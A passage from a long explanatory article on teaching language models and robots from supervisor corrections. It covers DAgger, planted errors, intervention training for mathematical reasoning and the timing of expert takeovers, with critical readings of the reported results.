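| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One takeover per attempt | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with the smaller student and by 3.6 with the larger one. The researchers could run only 466 of the 500 problems, so these leads amount to about 18 and 17 problems. Either lead could be partly luck, though the methods rank in the same order for both students. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative, because that method trained on only 293 tasks, while the others had 2,338 available.

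All these scores, like those of Lauffer and colleagues, come from comparisons of ways to train small models, so they don't measure what the best current systems can do.

Li and colleagues also checked whether DAgger had reduced covariate shift. They let the smaller student work alone and measured the average penalty from the formula above, which is lower when the student behaves more like the expert. With behavior cloning, the penalty fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Further practice on the expert's text had made the student less like the expert in situations that arose from the student's own output. With DAgger, the penalty stayed near 0.10. This is the clearest sign in these studies that language models have the same problem as robots. It also fits the theory that corrections are most useful when the learner can't fully copy the expert, since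 a 4-billion-parameter model probably can't copy a 30-billion-parameter one exactly.

The theory also requires an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes, and that is less certain for text. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how often the stronger model reached the right answer when it continued a student's attempt from various points. In attempts that were going well, it succeeded at least 93% of the time. But in failed attempts, over half of the tokens came at points from which it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Those tokens made up about a third of all the text the student trained on. Some of the problems were too hard for the stronger model, but it could have solved many others without the student's mistakes in front of it.

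It's also unclear how recent the student's attempts need to be. DAgger collects new ones every round. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that collecting attempts once, before training starts, takes less compute and can give better accuracy. Those attempts still came from the student, so the finding doesn't support returning to expert demonstrations. It suggests that old attempts may be a smaller problem than Lauffer and colleagues feared.

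### Planting errors for the model to correct

Collecting and correcting a model's real errors takes a lot of work. Self-driving researchers found an easier way to teach recovery by randomly shifting the simulated camera during training and teaching the program to steer back into the lane. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach with text in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*.

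The researchers started with correct traces for multiplying four-digit numbers and for solving small Sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid. In a fifth of the traces, they planted one to four errors. After each error came the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. In the multiplication example, this would read "17 × 4 = 58. Ah! I made a mistake. 17 × 4 = 68." They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to write the admission and the correct step, but not the error.

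To make the planted errors realistic, they first trained models on correct traces alone and studied the mistakes these models made. For multiplication, they then compared the planted errors with natural ones. They took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for each step where one occurred. The planted errors included the exact natural error in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases.

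The models still recognized far fewer natural errors than planted ones. The researchers cut off a trace right after its first error, had the model continue, and checked whether it admitted the error. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. The researchers calculated coverage only for multiplication, so those figures don't apply to the Sudoku result. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, even though the planted errors covered 99.0% of the natural ones.

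Overall accuracy improved by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku it improved by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

The natural errors in this test came from a twin of each model that had trained only on correct traces. The twin's errors are probably similar to the model's own, but a model that has also trained on planted errors may make somewhat different ones.

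### Does a mismatch between errors explain the failure?

Wu and colleagues think the models learned to recognize planted errors but not their own. Planted errors are largely random, while a model's own errors depend on the problem and on what it has already written. An error can also count as covered even if it turns up only once in 10,000 tries, which would make it very rare in training.

An older experiment supports this explanation. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a mathematics problem, then reread its answer and rewrite it if necessary, without telling it whether the answer was right. They fine-tuned the model on pairs of a wrong first answer and a right second one. During training, the model got better at correcting first answers from its original version but worse at correcting its own new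 ones, even though the errors it trained on were natural and came from a slightly earlier version of the same model.

Kumar and colleagues also found that their fine-tuned models often improved their first answer and then made few or no changes the second time. On the training problems, this can work as well as learning to correct mistakes. A better match wouldn't solve this problem, since ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh answers led to the same behavior.

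Their method, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. The first stage rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to what the original model would write. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the second answer's reward minus the first's. This bonus raises the total reward when the model corrects a wrong answer and lowers it when the model spoils a right one. With SCoRe, accuracy rose by 4.4 points between the first answer and the second, from 60.0% to 64.4%. With fine-tuning on pairs, it rose by 1.8 points, and with the original model, it fell by 11.2 points. These results are from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, which rewrote whole answers without a supervisor. They are useful here mainly as early evidence that both problems exist.

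Planted errors sometimes work, however, which is evidence against the mismatch explanation. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. Models trained on errors followed by corrections became more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text, even when about half of the steps had an error planted before them. Quite crude errors, such as a step copied from later in the solution and then corrected, worked nearly as well as carefully designed ones.

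The timing and extent of training made a large difference. Ye and colleagues took a model that had learned only from error-free text and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on errors and corrections, which hardly improved its accuracy. Fine-tuning all of its parameters did improve accuracy, given enough data. So Wu and colleagues' failure could come partly from how much they trained their models and at what stage, as well as from the errors they chose.

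Another possibility is that natural errors are harder to notice. If a model calculates 17 × 4 as 58, checking the line will probably give 58 again. A planted error usually falls on a step that the model would have got right, so it stands out. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 still recognized 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones. When the models identified a mistake but failed to fix it, they almost always repeated the same wrong step.

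*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these two explanations more directly by putting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models without special reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. They had the knowledge to fix these errors but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. However, the models hadn't made these errors themselves. When Tsui took errors that the models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

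Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku partly to rule out difficulty as the cause, since anyone can check a move against the row and column. But half of the Sudoku errors they planted filled a square that could still have held more than one number. Noticing such an error requires working out every number that could go in the square, which is harder than spotting a repeated number. If most of the natural errors were of this kind, difficulty could still explain some of the fall from 94% to 8%.

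The most direct test is to train a model on corrections of its own errors, which removes most of the mismatch. The results are mixed. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) made training data from a model's own failed attempts and reports significantly better reasoning. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found no reliable benefit. In that experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A teacher model that could see the reference solution then wrote corrections, and the researchers kept those that led to a right answer. The more the student trained on the corrections, the better it predicted new ones. But it did worse at continuing from an error without help than a student trained by on-policy distillation alone. This was a pilot with only 48 training updates, so longer training might give a different result.

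## How does intervention training for mathematical reasoning work, and how much does it add?

Intervention training (InT), which Yang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on correcting a model's own mathematical errors. Like the pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol, InT fine-tunes the model on corrections only briefly. But a much longer stage of reinforcement learning follows, so the corrections just have to give the model a better starting point.

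Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters, writes the attempts and, when given a reference solution, also acts as the supervisor. The method relies on the model being able to compare a failed attempt with a correct solution even when it can't solve the problem.

### From a failed attempt to a correction

The researchers first collected problems that were too hard for the model. From three public sets of competition problems, they selected those the model failed to solve in 64 attempts (128 for one set). They added 360 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and reserved its other 40 for testing. Most problems came with a reference solution, and Google's Gemini wrote the missing ones.

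For each problem, the procedure is:

1. The model attempts the problem and fails. The researchers split its trace into steps at the blank lines.
2. The same model receives the problem, the reference solution and the failed trace. Its instructions are to act as the teacher of an olympiad class and check the "student's" steps one by one.
3. It picks the first critical error. This must be a false statement or a bad inference that derails the argument, and the student must not have put it right later in the trace.
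4. It writes one replacement step in the student's voice, which should sketch how to go on without giving away the answer.
5. The researchers discard the correction if it contains the final answer.
6. The model continues from the correction 32 times, now without the reference solution. The researchers keep the correction if at least one continuation gets the right answer.
7. They fine-tune the model on the prefix and the correction.
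8. They run outcome-reward reinforcement learning on the same problems.

One example in the paper concerns an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The task is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms, which is 2,026. The model's failed trace included the claim that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat, so the number had to be infinite. The correction was to consider sequences of only 0s and 1s, such as the Fibonacci word, which never becomes periodic and has exactly k + 1 different blocks of length k.

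This correction addresses the actual mistake, but it also shows that the guard against leaks is weak. It passes the check because it doesn't contain the number 2,026, yet substituting k = 2,025 into k + 1 gives that answer. It also includes a garbled remark that every block appears "exactly once in a certain pattern", when each block of the Fibonacci word recurs repeatedly. The test in step 6 wouldn't catch either problem, because it checks only whether a continuation ends in the right answer.

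### What the fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning makes two things more likely: the correct steps that the model had already written, and the correction. If t* is the number of the wrong step, counting from 0, the loss for one trace is:

loss = −log π(correction | problem, prefix) − Σ log π(step t | problem, earlier steps), summed over t = 0, …, t* − 1

The first term is the loss on the correction alone, which Yakovleva and colleagues used. The sum also includes the loss on the prefix. Without it, the fine-tuned model might start its solutions differently and never reach the situation that the correction addresses. This training does not use the continuation after the correction.

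The sum in Yang and colleagues' printed formula runs to t*, which is almost certainly a misprint for t* − 1. Taken literally, the formula would train the model on its own error. In the multiplication example, it would make both 17 × 4 = 58 and 17 × 4 = 68 more likely after the same two lines. The paper's algorithm joins the correction to the steps before the error and leaves the error out, and the instructions that Yang and colleagues published with their code describe the training text as the correct prefix plus the intervention.

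Fine-tuning makes four passes over 1,076 corrected traces in batches of 64, for a total of about 67 updates. Reinforcement learning then runs for 400 steps, with eight attempts at each problem.

A small improvement from fine-tuning can matter a lot during reinforcement learning. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts then contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the others. If fine-tuning raises the success rate to one in 50, about 15% of groups contain a success. The researchers found that fewer training problems had no successful attempts when reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model.

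### Do the corrections rescue failed attempts?

Before any training, Yang and colleagues tested whether the corrections were useful. They took 334 problems with no success in 128 attempts and let the model continue from four different points:

| The model continues from | Problems solved, of 334 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 40 | 0.098% |
| Just before the error | 31 | 0.073% |
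| The error | 29 | 0.071% |
| The correction | 80 | 1.56% |

(The two columns don't quite fit the stated 32 attempts per problem. Solving 40 problems takes at least 40 successes, which would be 0.37% of 334 × 32 attempts. A rate of 0.098% implies at least 120 attempts per problem. This doesn't affect the comparison if every row had the same number.)

Attempts that continued from a correction succeeded 22 times as often as attempts that continued from the error. Starting the problem over is a harder baseline to beat, because a failed attempt can always be discarded, but corrections still doubled the number of problems solved compared with starting over. Even so, more than 98% of the attempts that continued from a correction failed, and 254 problems stayed unsolved.

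Going back to just before the error did not help, so the benefit came from the correction's content, not its location. Much of that content came from the reference solution. Without one, the model's corrections led to 47 solved problems. A better supervisor also helped, and the smaller model solved 101 problems when a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the corrections with the reference solutions.

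A simpler way to use a reference solution is to give the model a hint, here a piece from the first third of the solution. The researchers compared hints and corrections on 176 other problems. The model solved 11 with hints, 18 with corrections and 25 with both. The comparison is biased against hints, however, because the model had already failed each of these problems 16 times with a hint, so any that could easily be solved with a hint had been excluded. The result is better evidence that the two methods can be combined than that corrections are superior.

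Of the 4,048 problems, 1,076 had a correction that led to a success, so nearly three-quarters were dropped. The remaining problems were probably only slightly too hard for the model. Checking the corrections also took a lot of compute, since 32 continuations for each problem meant about 130,000 attempts before training began.

### How much of the final score comes from corrections?

After training, Yang and colleagues tested the models on four sets of competition problems. In the table below, the scores for IMO-AnswerBench and the November 2025 HMMT (a student tournament) are the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. The scores for AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, both at olympiad level, are the percentage of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. The last column is the mean of the four scores.

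| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68 | 41.61 | 26.24 | 20.79 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 23.46 | 46.46 | 35.21 | 22.72 | 32.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 16.89 | 47.27 | 33.34 | 22.23 | 29.9 |
| Reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.56 | 27.45 | 25.19 | 20.51 | 21.2 |
| Self-reflections, then reinforcement learning | 15.53 | 38.65 | 36.72 | 23.93 | 28.7 |
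| Corrections, then reinforcement learning | 25.62 | 49.77 | 36.16 | 28.22 | 34.9 |

The paper's abstract features a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, most of which came from reinforcement learning rather than corrections. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score by 11.8 points, and starting from the corrected model added 2.2, together more than doubling the score. Reinforcement learning alone was also enough to slightly outscore gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI that scored 23.36%.

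Corrections look somewhat better when the four tests are averaged. Reinforcement learning alone raises the mean score by 6.9 points, and corrections add another 3.0. The gain from corrections ranges from about 1 point on AMO-Bench to 5.5 on Apex Shortlist.

The researchers report a different average, 33.72 against 28.26 for reinforcement learning alone, because they also include the score on the training problems. Corrections added 15.4 points to that score, so including it nearly doubles their apparent benefit. But a model can score well on training problems partly by memorizing them. These were also the problems on which corrections had already worked, since the others had dropped out.

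Even the 3 points are uncertain. The IMO-AnswerBench test has only 40 problems, which the researchers picked by hand for answers that are easy to check. They ran 128 attempts at each, so the score for these problems is fairly precise. But going from never solving one problem to always solving it would raise a model's score by 2.5 points, more than the corrections added on this test. The results table gives no margins of error, so it isn't clear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

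Reinforcement learning alone ran for the same 400 steps, but it had no reference solutions and no extra training to make up for the effort of finding and checking corrections. The other comparisons are fairer in that they also use reference solutions.

Training the model to copy the reference solutions before reinforcement learning left it with a mean score of 21.2 on new problems, worse than with no training at all. On the training problems, it scored 19.07, compared with 13.47 after reinforcement learning alone. This pattern is what one would expect from memorization.

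The closest comparison is with self-reflections, where the same model sees the same kind of reference solution and its own failed attempt, but rewrites the whole solution instead of one step. Corrections beat self-reflections by 6.2 points on average, though self-reflections did slightly better on AMO-Bench. This is fairly good evidence that changing one step works better than rewriting everything. However, the researchers used only corrections that led to a right answer, and they describe no such test for the rewritten solutions.

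The result for hints is harder to interpret because that model was trained on different problems, taken from a project on hints that two of the same researchers had worked on. The paper does not compare its method with step labels. Yang and colleagues say that no good process reward model was available for this family of models, and that collecting data for an earlier family had taken about three million attempts.

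### Results with a stronger supervisor

In the 2025 workshop version, *Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training*, the corrections came from an oracle, a supervisor that the researchers treat as reliable. An appendix to the later paper describes such experiments, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the oracle and a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the student.

On 235 problems, the student solved 98 when it started from scratch, 120 when it started just before the error Gemini found, and 145 when it also had Gemini's correction. Unlike in the later test, restarting before the error helped even without the correction. Gemini may have located the errors more accurately than the 4-billion-parameter model did. The problems were also easier, since the student could solve many without help.

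The researchers trained a model on corrections for only 64 problems. Reinforcement learning on these problems made no progress without the corrections, so they gave the comparison models a larger set of 1,216 problems that included the 64. On a separate test of hard problems, the model trained on corrections solved 23.6% at least once in eight attempts. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone reached 15.9%, and one that had first been trained to copy Gemini's full solutions reached 14.8%.

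On seven standard competition sets, the model trained with corrections averaged 29.7%, a small improvement over the 27.7% from reinforcement learning alone. More than half of the difference came from one competition, BRUMO. The two models were level on AIME, a well-known American contest, and the corrected model did worse on CMIMC, another competition. The clearer benefit is that 64 corrected problems helped the model at least as much as a training set 19 times larger.

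### Why might one corrected step work better than a full solution?

Yang and colleagues think intervention training works because corrected traces stay close to what the model would write anyway. They measured this with the average of −log π(token | text so far) under the original model, which is lower for text the model is more likely to write. Corrected traces had the lowest average, followed by self-reflections, text from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and reference solutions. Ranked from best to worst, the models' success after fine-tuning on each kind of text followed nearly the same order.

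Their explanation is that training has to take probability away from the words the model would have preferred in order to make unlikely text likely. If training stops early, the probabilities end up spread over many options. Entropy measures this spread. With two options, it is 0.06 when one has a 99% chance and 0.69 when both have 50%. A model with high entropy writes more randomly, so its attempts during reinforcement learning rarely succeed. If training continues, the model may master the new text but lose ways of reasoning that worked. Fine-tuning on corrections left entropy roughly unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on unfamiliar text raised it.

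This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of text types, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge on their project page. The types also differ in other ways that could help explain the results. A corrected trace addresses an error the model made, stops before the final answer, and has passed a test of usefulness, whereas a reference solution is complete and someone else wrote it without seeing the model's attempt.

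The measurement is also of little use for judging the corrections themselves, because a correction is short and often comes after thousands of tokens of the model's own text. The average for the whole trace would be low even if the correction had very high surprisal.

### Experiments that vary the distance

A better test would keep the method fixed and vary only how much the corrections may differ from the model's own writing. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, with agents that use tools. When all of an agent's attempts at a task fail, the same model looks at the grading criteria, finds the step that caused the failure and rewrites it. It also checks that the new step doesn't reveal anything the agent couldn't have known. The corrected attempt then goes directly into reinforcement learning.

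The researchers measured how surprising each rewritten step was to the agent, using its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log π(token | text so far))

A perplexity of 5 means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. They discarded rewritten steps above 5 and then tried removing this limit. These are the percentages of single attempts that succeeded on two kinds of task, for an agent with 8 billion parameters:

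| Training | Map navigation | Telephone company support |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 35.3 | 36.8 |
| Corrections, no limit on perplexity | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Corrections, perplexity of 5 or less | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| Corrections with the limit, but no check for leaks | 26.0 | 38.6 |

The limit added about 7 points on both tasks, so distance from the model's own writing seems to matter. But about two-thirds of the benefit remained without any limit, so closeness can't fully explain it. A very surprising step may also be a bad one, in which case the limit improves the quality of the corrections as well as their familiarity. On navigation, a limit of 3 excluded too many useful corrections, and a limit of 20 made training unstable.

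Removing the check did far more harm. On navigation, the agent then did worse than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The check also rejects made-up tool results and other unreasonable steps, so leaks may not explain all of the harm. Still, the result is a reason to worry about InT's simple rule against corrections that contain the final answer.

Chen and colleagues also had a model with 397 billion parameters correct an agent with 9 billion. On a set of 20 hard tasks, the agent learned less from these corrections than from its own. The researchers attribute this to the larger model's writing being less familiar to the agent. With InT, the larger supervisor's corrections rescued more attempts, but this was measured before any training. Corrections that rescue more attempts may still be harder to learn from.

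In *MInTRL*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) varied how much of each attempt the supervisor writes. Their student solves mathematics and programming problems. In mathematics, it writes about 512 tokens at a time, and the supervisor reviews each piece, up to four times per attempt. If the supervisor finds a mistake, it cuts the text at the first wrong step and writes up to 64 tokens, and the student continues from there. The training rewards only the final result.

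The student performed best when the supervisor had written about 2% to 4% of the tokens. With much more than that, it did worse than a student trained the same way without corrections. This fits the idea that a little outside text helps but a lot is hard to learn from. However, the researchers increased the supervisor's share by allowing more reviews and longer corrections, and more reviews also give an imperfect supervisor more chances to spoil a correct step.

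The mathematics scores also indicate how much corrections add. They are averages over three competition sets. The "strict" and "relaxed" versions of the method differ in how freely training can raise the probability of the supervisor's words.

| Student | Supervisor | Reinforcement learning alone | Corrections, strict | Corrections, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.7 | 29.6 | 35.5 |
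| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 52.7 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | The same model with extra information | 47.3 | 52.3 | 48.5 |

The smallest student gained a lot, but the 4-billion-parameter models gained a few points at most, much as with InT. Qwen3-4B scored 14.8 before training, so reinforcement learning alone accounted for most of its improvement. In one case, the corrected student did slightly worse than reinforcement learning alone. The training formula also changed, which may explain part of each difference. For the first two students, Chen and colleagues report the saved version of each model that did best on the tests, which tends to inflate the scores.

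Corrections seem to add most when a model rarely succeeds by itself. *Rollout-Time Intervention* found a similar pattern in agents. On navigation, corrections raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's score by 22 points, but they added only about 3 points for a newer 9-billion-parameter agent, which already reached 71% with reinforcement learning alone. On the 20 hard tasks, the newer agent reached 85% with corrections, compared with 52.5% with reinforcement learning alone.

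Neither study replicates InT. Both put the corrected attempts directly into reinforcement learning, without a separate stage of fine-tuning on corrections, and neither includes InT in its comparisons. No student model in these experiments had more than 9 billion parameters, so we don't know whether a much larger model would gain as much.

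## When should the correction come?

InT always puts the correction at the first error. A robot's supervisor usually can't do this, because an error becomes visible only after the robot has made it. The supervisor has to choose when to step in, and this choice can greatly affect how much the robot learns.

Suppose a robot can open a drawer, pick up an object and put it inside, but its usual grasp fails when someone turns the object. A complete attempt takes 200 actions: 80 to open the drawer, 60 to grasp the object and 60 to put it away. If an expert controls the robot from the start, only 60 of the expert's 200 actions demonstrate the new grasp. If the expert takes over once the drawer is open, 60 of 120 do, so 12,000 expert actions give 100 examples of the grasp instead of 60.

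Waiting longer to correct the robot saves more actions but changes what the correction teaches. If the robot has already knocked the object over, the expert has to back the arm away and set the object upright first. The recording shows this repair but may leave out the ordinary grasp that would have made it unnecessary.

### A robot that asks for help

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, built a system that tries to ask for help at the right moment. One part of the robot's model interprets the camera images and the instruction, and passes a long list of numbers to another part, which produces the movements. In demonstrations of familiar tasks, these lists differ from each other mainly in a limited number of ways. The researchers find those ways with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and measure how much of the current list they fail to explain:

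score = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖

Here z is the current list, μ is the average list in the demonstrations, and P keeps only the part of the difference between them that the main ways of varying can explain. The score tends to be higher in less familiar situations. To set a threshold, the researchers record the highest score in each successful attempt under familiar conditions and choose a value that only a small share of these scores exceed. When the score passes the threshold, an expert takes over and finishes the task.

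The system then uses the expert's first few actions to judge the timing. If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the takeover probably came too late. If the expert undoes nothing and the robot would have chosen nearly the same actions, it probably came too early. The threshold changes accordingly:

new threshold = old threshold × exp(−β × y)

y is 1 after a late takeover, −1 after an early one and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the change. With β = 0.1, a threshold of 10 falls to about 9.05 after a late takeover, so the robot asks sooner next time. After an early takeover, it rises to about 11.05.

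This rule adjusts the threshold using only takeovers. If the threshold is so high that the robot fails without asking for help, no expert takes over and the rule can't lower the threshold. On the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues compared the system with and without the rule, the robot learned more with it.

### How much does the timing matter?

In the most direct test, a simulated version of the drawer task with an unfamiliar grasp, the expert took over at one of six fixed steps, without the automatic gate. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the same model, each on the same number of expert actions. The robot succeeded 42% of the time after training on immediate takeovers and 78% after training on takeovers at step 80.

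An immediate takeover is a full demonstration. In a separate comparison on what appears to be the same task, full demonstrations also gave 42%, and waiting until the robot failed gave 35%. So a takeover can come too late as well as too early. TimelyDAgger's own gate reached 66%, much better than either extreme but below the result for step 80. However, a fixed step is useful only if the difficulty comes at about the same point in every attempt and the supervisor knows where that is.

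The main comparison covered 15 combinations of a task and a robot model. These are the average success rates after training, with equal numbers of expert actions within each combination:

| When the expert takes over | Average success |
|---|---|
| At the start (full demonstrations) | 49% |
| After a failure | 47% |
| When Diff-DAgger asks for help | 52% |
| When TimelyDAgger asks for help | 70% |

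In Diff-DAgger, an earlier method, the robot asks for help when its action model has an unusually high training loss on the current situation. TimelyDAgger had the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations.

Takeover after a failure did worse than full demonstrations in 12 of the 15. No people took part in these simulations. A fixed rule for detecting failure triggered the takeover, and a program supplied the expert's actions, so the result doesn't show that letting people decide when to step in works worse.

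In a test on a real robot, the task was to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board that the researchers had moved. TimelyDAgger again did best, but this time human-gated takeovers came second, ahead of full demonstrations. The robot mainly needed help with plugging in the cable, the last step, so full demonstrations included many actions for steps it could already do. These results come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials per method, so they are weaker evidence than the simulations.

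Zhao and colleagues also measured what share of the expert's actions dealt with the part of the task that had changed. In one cube-stacking task, the share was 88% with TimelyDAgger, 49% with full demonstrations and 24% with takeover after a failure. Success rates followed the same order, at 81%, 49% and 29%. But a higher share doesn't always help much. In a task with unfamiliar household objects, TimelyDAgger raised the share from 49% to 92%, but success rose only from 48% to 52%.

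The household-object task also shows that predicting failure is different from choosing a good moment to step in. Diff-DAgger's warnings distinguished failed attempts from successful ones almost perfectly, scoring 98 out of 100 on a standard measure. But training on its takeovers led to a 42% success rate, lower than the rate from training on full demonstrations.

### When do people step in?

The eight participants in *Q-OIL* supervised 24 training runs with about 200,000 time steps in total. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and were in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

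For each task, the researchers trained a reference program that could estimate how close the robot was to finishing. They used it to test two explanations of human timing. If people react to bad actions, the robot's actions should be worse than usual at the moments when people step in. They were about as good as at other times. The difference was in the robot's recent progress:

progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

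The reference program's estimate, V, is higher when the robot is closer to success. People tended to step in after V had leveled off or fallen.

In held-out data, a rule based on progress identified 61% of the time steps at which people intervened, while a rule based on bad actions identified 45%. But only 17.5% of the time steps that the progress rule flagged were real interventions, so progress only partly explains when people intervene. The finding may also partly reflect the study's protocol, in which participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

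If people wait for a stall, their corrections will often come late. A robot may stop making progress because of a bad grip it took many steps earlier, and the person will then have to fix the grip before doing anything else.

The participants' corrections were also inefficient. After a corrective action, the shortest way to finish the task was on average 3.16 times as long as it would have been after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. The participants steered with a 3D mouse and started from situations that someone giving a demonstration would normally avoid.

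They also couldn't see what the robot was learning to do. A person might steer it toward grasping an object from the left when it was learning to grasp from the right. Both can work, but copying both may confuse the robot. This is one reason the researchers treat corrections as suggestions about what to try. The same could happen with text if a supervisor has a different proof in mind from the one the model has started.

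Frequent interventions burden the supervisor, who each time has to stop other work, understand the situation and take control smoothly. LazyDAgger, a 2021 method, was designed to reduce this switching. Zhao and colleagues describe it as regulating when interventions start and how long they last, to balance the robot's performance against the burden on the supervisor. Longer interventions mean fewer switches, but according to *AutoIntervene* they also fill the training data with things the robot can already do. TimelyDAgger avoids repeated switching by never giving control back to the robot during an attempt, so the expert also has to do everything after the difficult part.

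### Going back before correcting

Another way to deal with a late takeover is to return the robot to a familiar situation first. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, trained two-armed robots this way on tasks such as putting a shirt on a hanger. Operators stepped in when failure seemed imminent and followed two rules:

1. Move the robot back to a position it knows from demonstrations, then complete the current part of the task.
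2. End the attempt as soon as the intervention is over.

To help operators follow the first rule, the screen showed a heat map of where the robot's grippers had usually been during demonstrations. The second rule exists because the operator has partly created the situation in which the next part of the task begins. The robot might never reach that situation alone, so the operator should work on the earlier parts until the robot can get through them.

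The robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of trials after training on 5 hours of data. An earlier project needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75% on a similar task. This comparison is rough because the robots and other details differed. In tests on their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that their method was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations and did better than HG-DAgger.

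They expect going back to help because it is usually easier than finishing the task. A robot can start putting a shirt on a hanger from many positions, but the shirt is properly on the hanger in only a few. A robot that can get back to a good starting position can also try again. If each try succeeds half the time, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

People seldom go back unless asked. When operators in a simulated assembly task didn't have to follow the first rule, they spent 3 to 10 times as long pushing the task forward as going back. With the rule, the ratio was between 1 and 2. In *Q-OIL*, some of the takeovers that left the robot further from its goal may have been sensible retreats, which the paper's measure of progress would count as failures.

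In the same simulated task, ending the attempt after each intervention gave better results than letting the robot continue. The evidence that the retreats themselves caused the improvement is less clear. Robots from later training rounds recovered from trouble and succeeded more often, but they had also trained on more data of every kind.

### Rewinding a trace

Going back is much easier with text, because cutting a trace just before an error returns the model to exactly the state it was in then. A supervisor can therefore notice an error late and still correct it where it occurred. In the multiplication example, the supervisor might not notice anything wrong until the final answer, 398, which can't be right because 24 is divisible by 3 and 398 isn't. The supervisor can still go back and change 17 × 4 = 58 to 17 × 4 = 68.

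Most of the trade-off for robots therefore disappears when the correction is a single step of reasoning. The supervisor doesn't have to make a repair after noticing an error late, or write the part before the error, because the model has already written it. InT takes full advantage of this by searching for the error only after the whole attempt has failed. The main drawback is having to read the attempt to find the error.

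Developers could also adapt TimelyDAgger's two checks to text. If the model already gave the correction a high probability, the supervisor has probably chosen a step the model could do anyway. If the correction begins by taking back the previous line, it should probably have come earlier.

But rewinding teaches the model only to avoid errors, and nobody will delete its mistakes when it works alone. Hu and colleagues found it useful to show robots how to recover from errors. To show a language model how to recover, developers would have to leave some errors in the traces, as in the experiments on planted errors.

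Rewinding is also harder when a model acts as an agent. Deleting its last ten turns restores the conversation but not the files it has changed. In a test environment, developers can usually restore a saved copy of the files as well. They can't take back an email or a payment, so the supervisor has to step in before it is sent, and timing matters much as it does for a robot. When an action is reversible but nobody has saved a copy, the supervisor can undo the damage first and then continue with the task, much as in RaC.

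Lauffer and colleagues tested the timing of takeovers with software agents. Their expert continued from wherever the student had got to, without rewinding anything. They divided the takeovers into three groups according to when the expert had stepped in. They then trained the student on 372 attempts from one group at a time, along with 372 demonstrations:

| Turn at which the expert took over | Problems solved |
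|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 31.0% |
| 7 to 15 | 32.4% |
| 16 to 30 | 32.6% |

They conclude that later switching improves the model more. This fits their other finding, that the student's and the expert's histories differ most in later turns. But the gap between the earliest and latest groups is only 8 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The student had solved 31.2% before this training, so training on any of the groups helped little.

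The comparison also differs from the controlled drawer test, in which Zhao and colleagues kept the number of expert actions equal across groups. Here the groups had equal numbers of attempts. An expert who takes over at turn 25 usually has less left to do than one who takes over at turn 3, so the late group probably reached its score with less expert text. But the researchers discarded attempts that the student finished before the expert could step in, which probably left the late group with more of the long tasks. Because the takeovers came at random turns, the experiment can't show whether it is better to step in just before the student's first mistake or some time after it.

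### Is the first error the right place?

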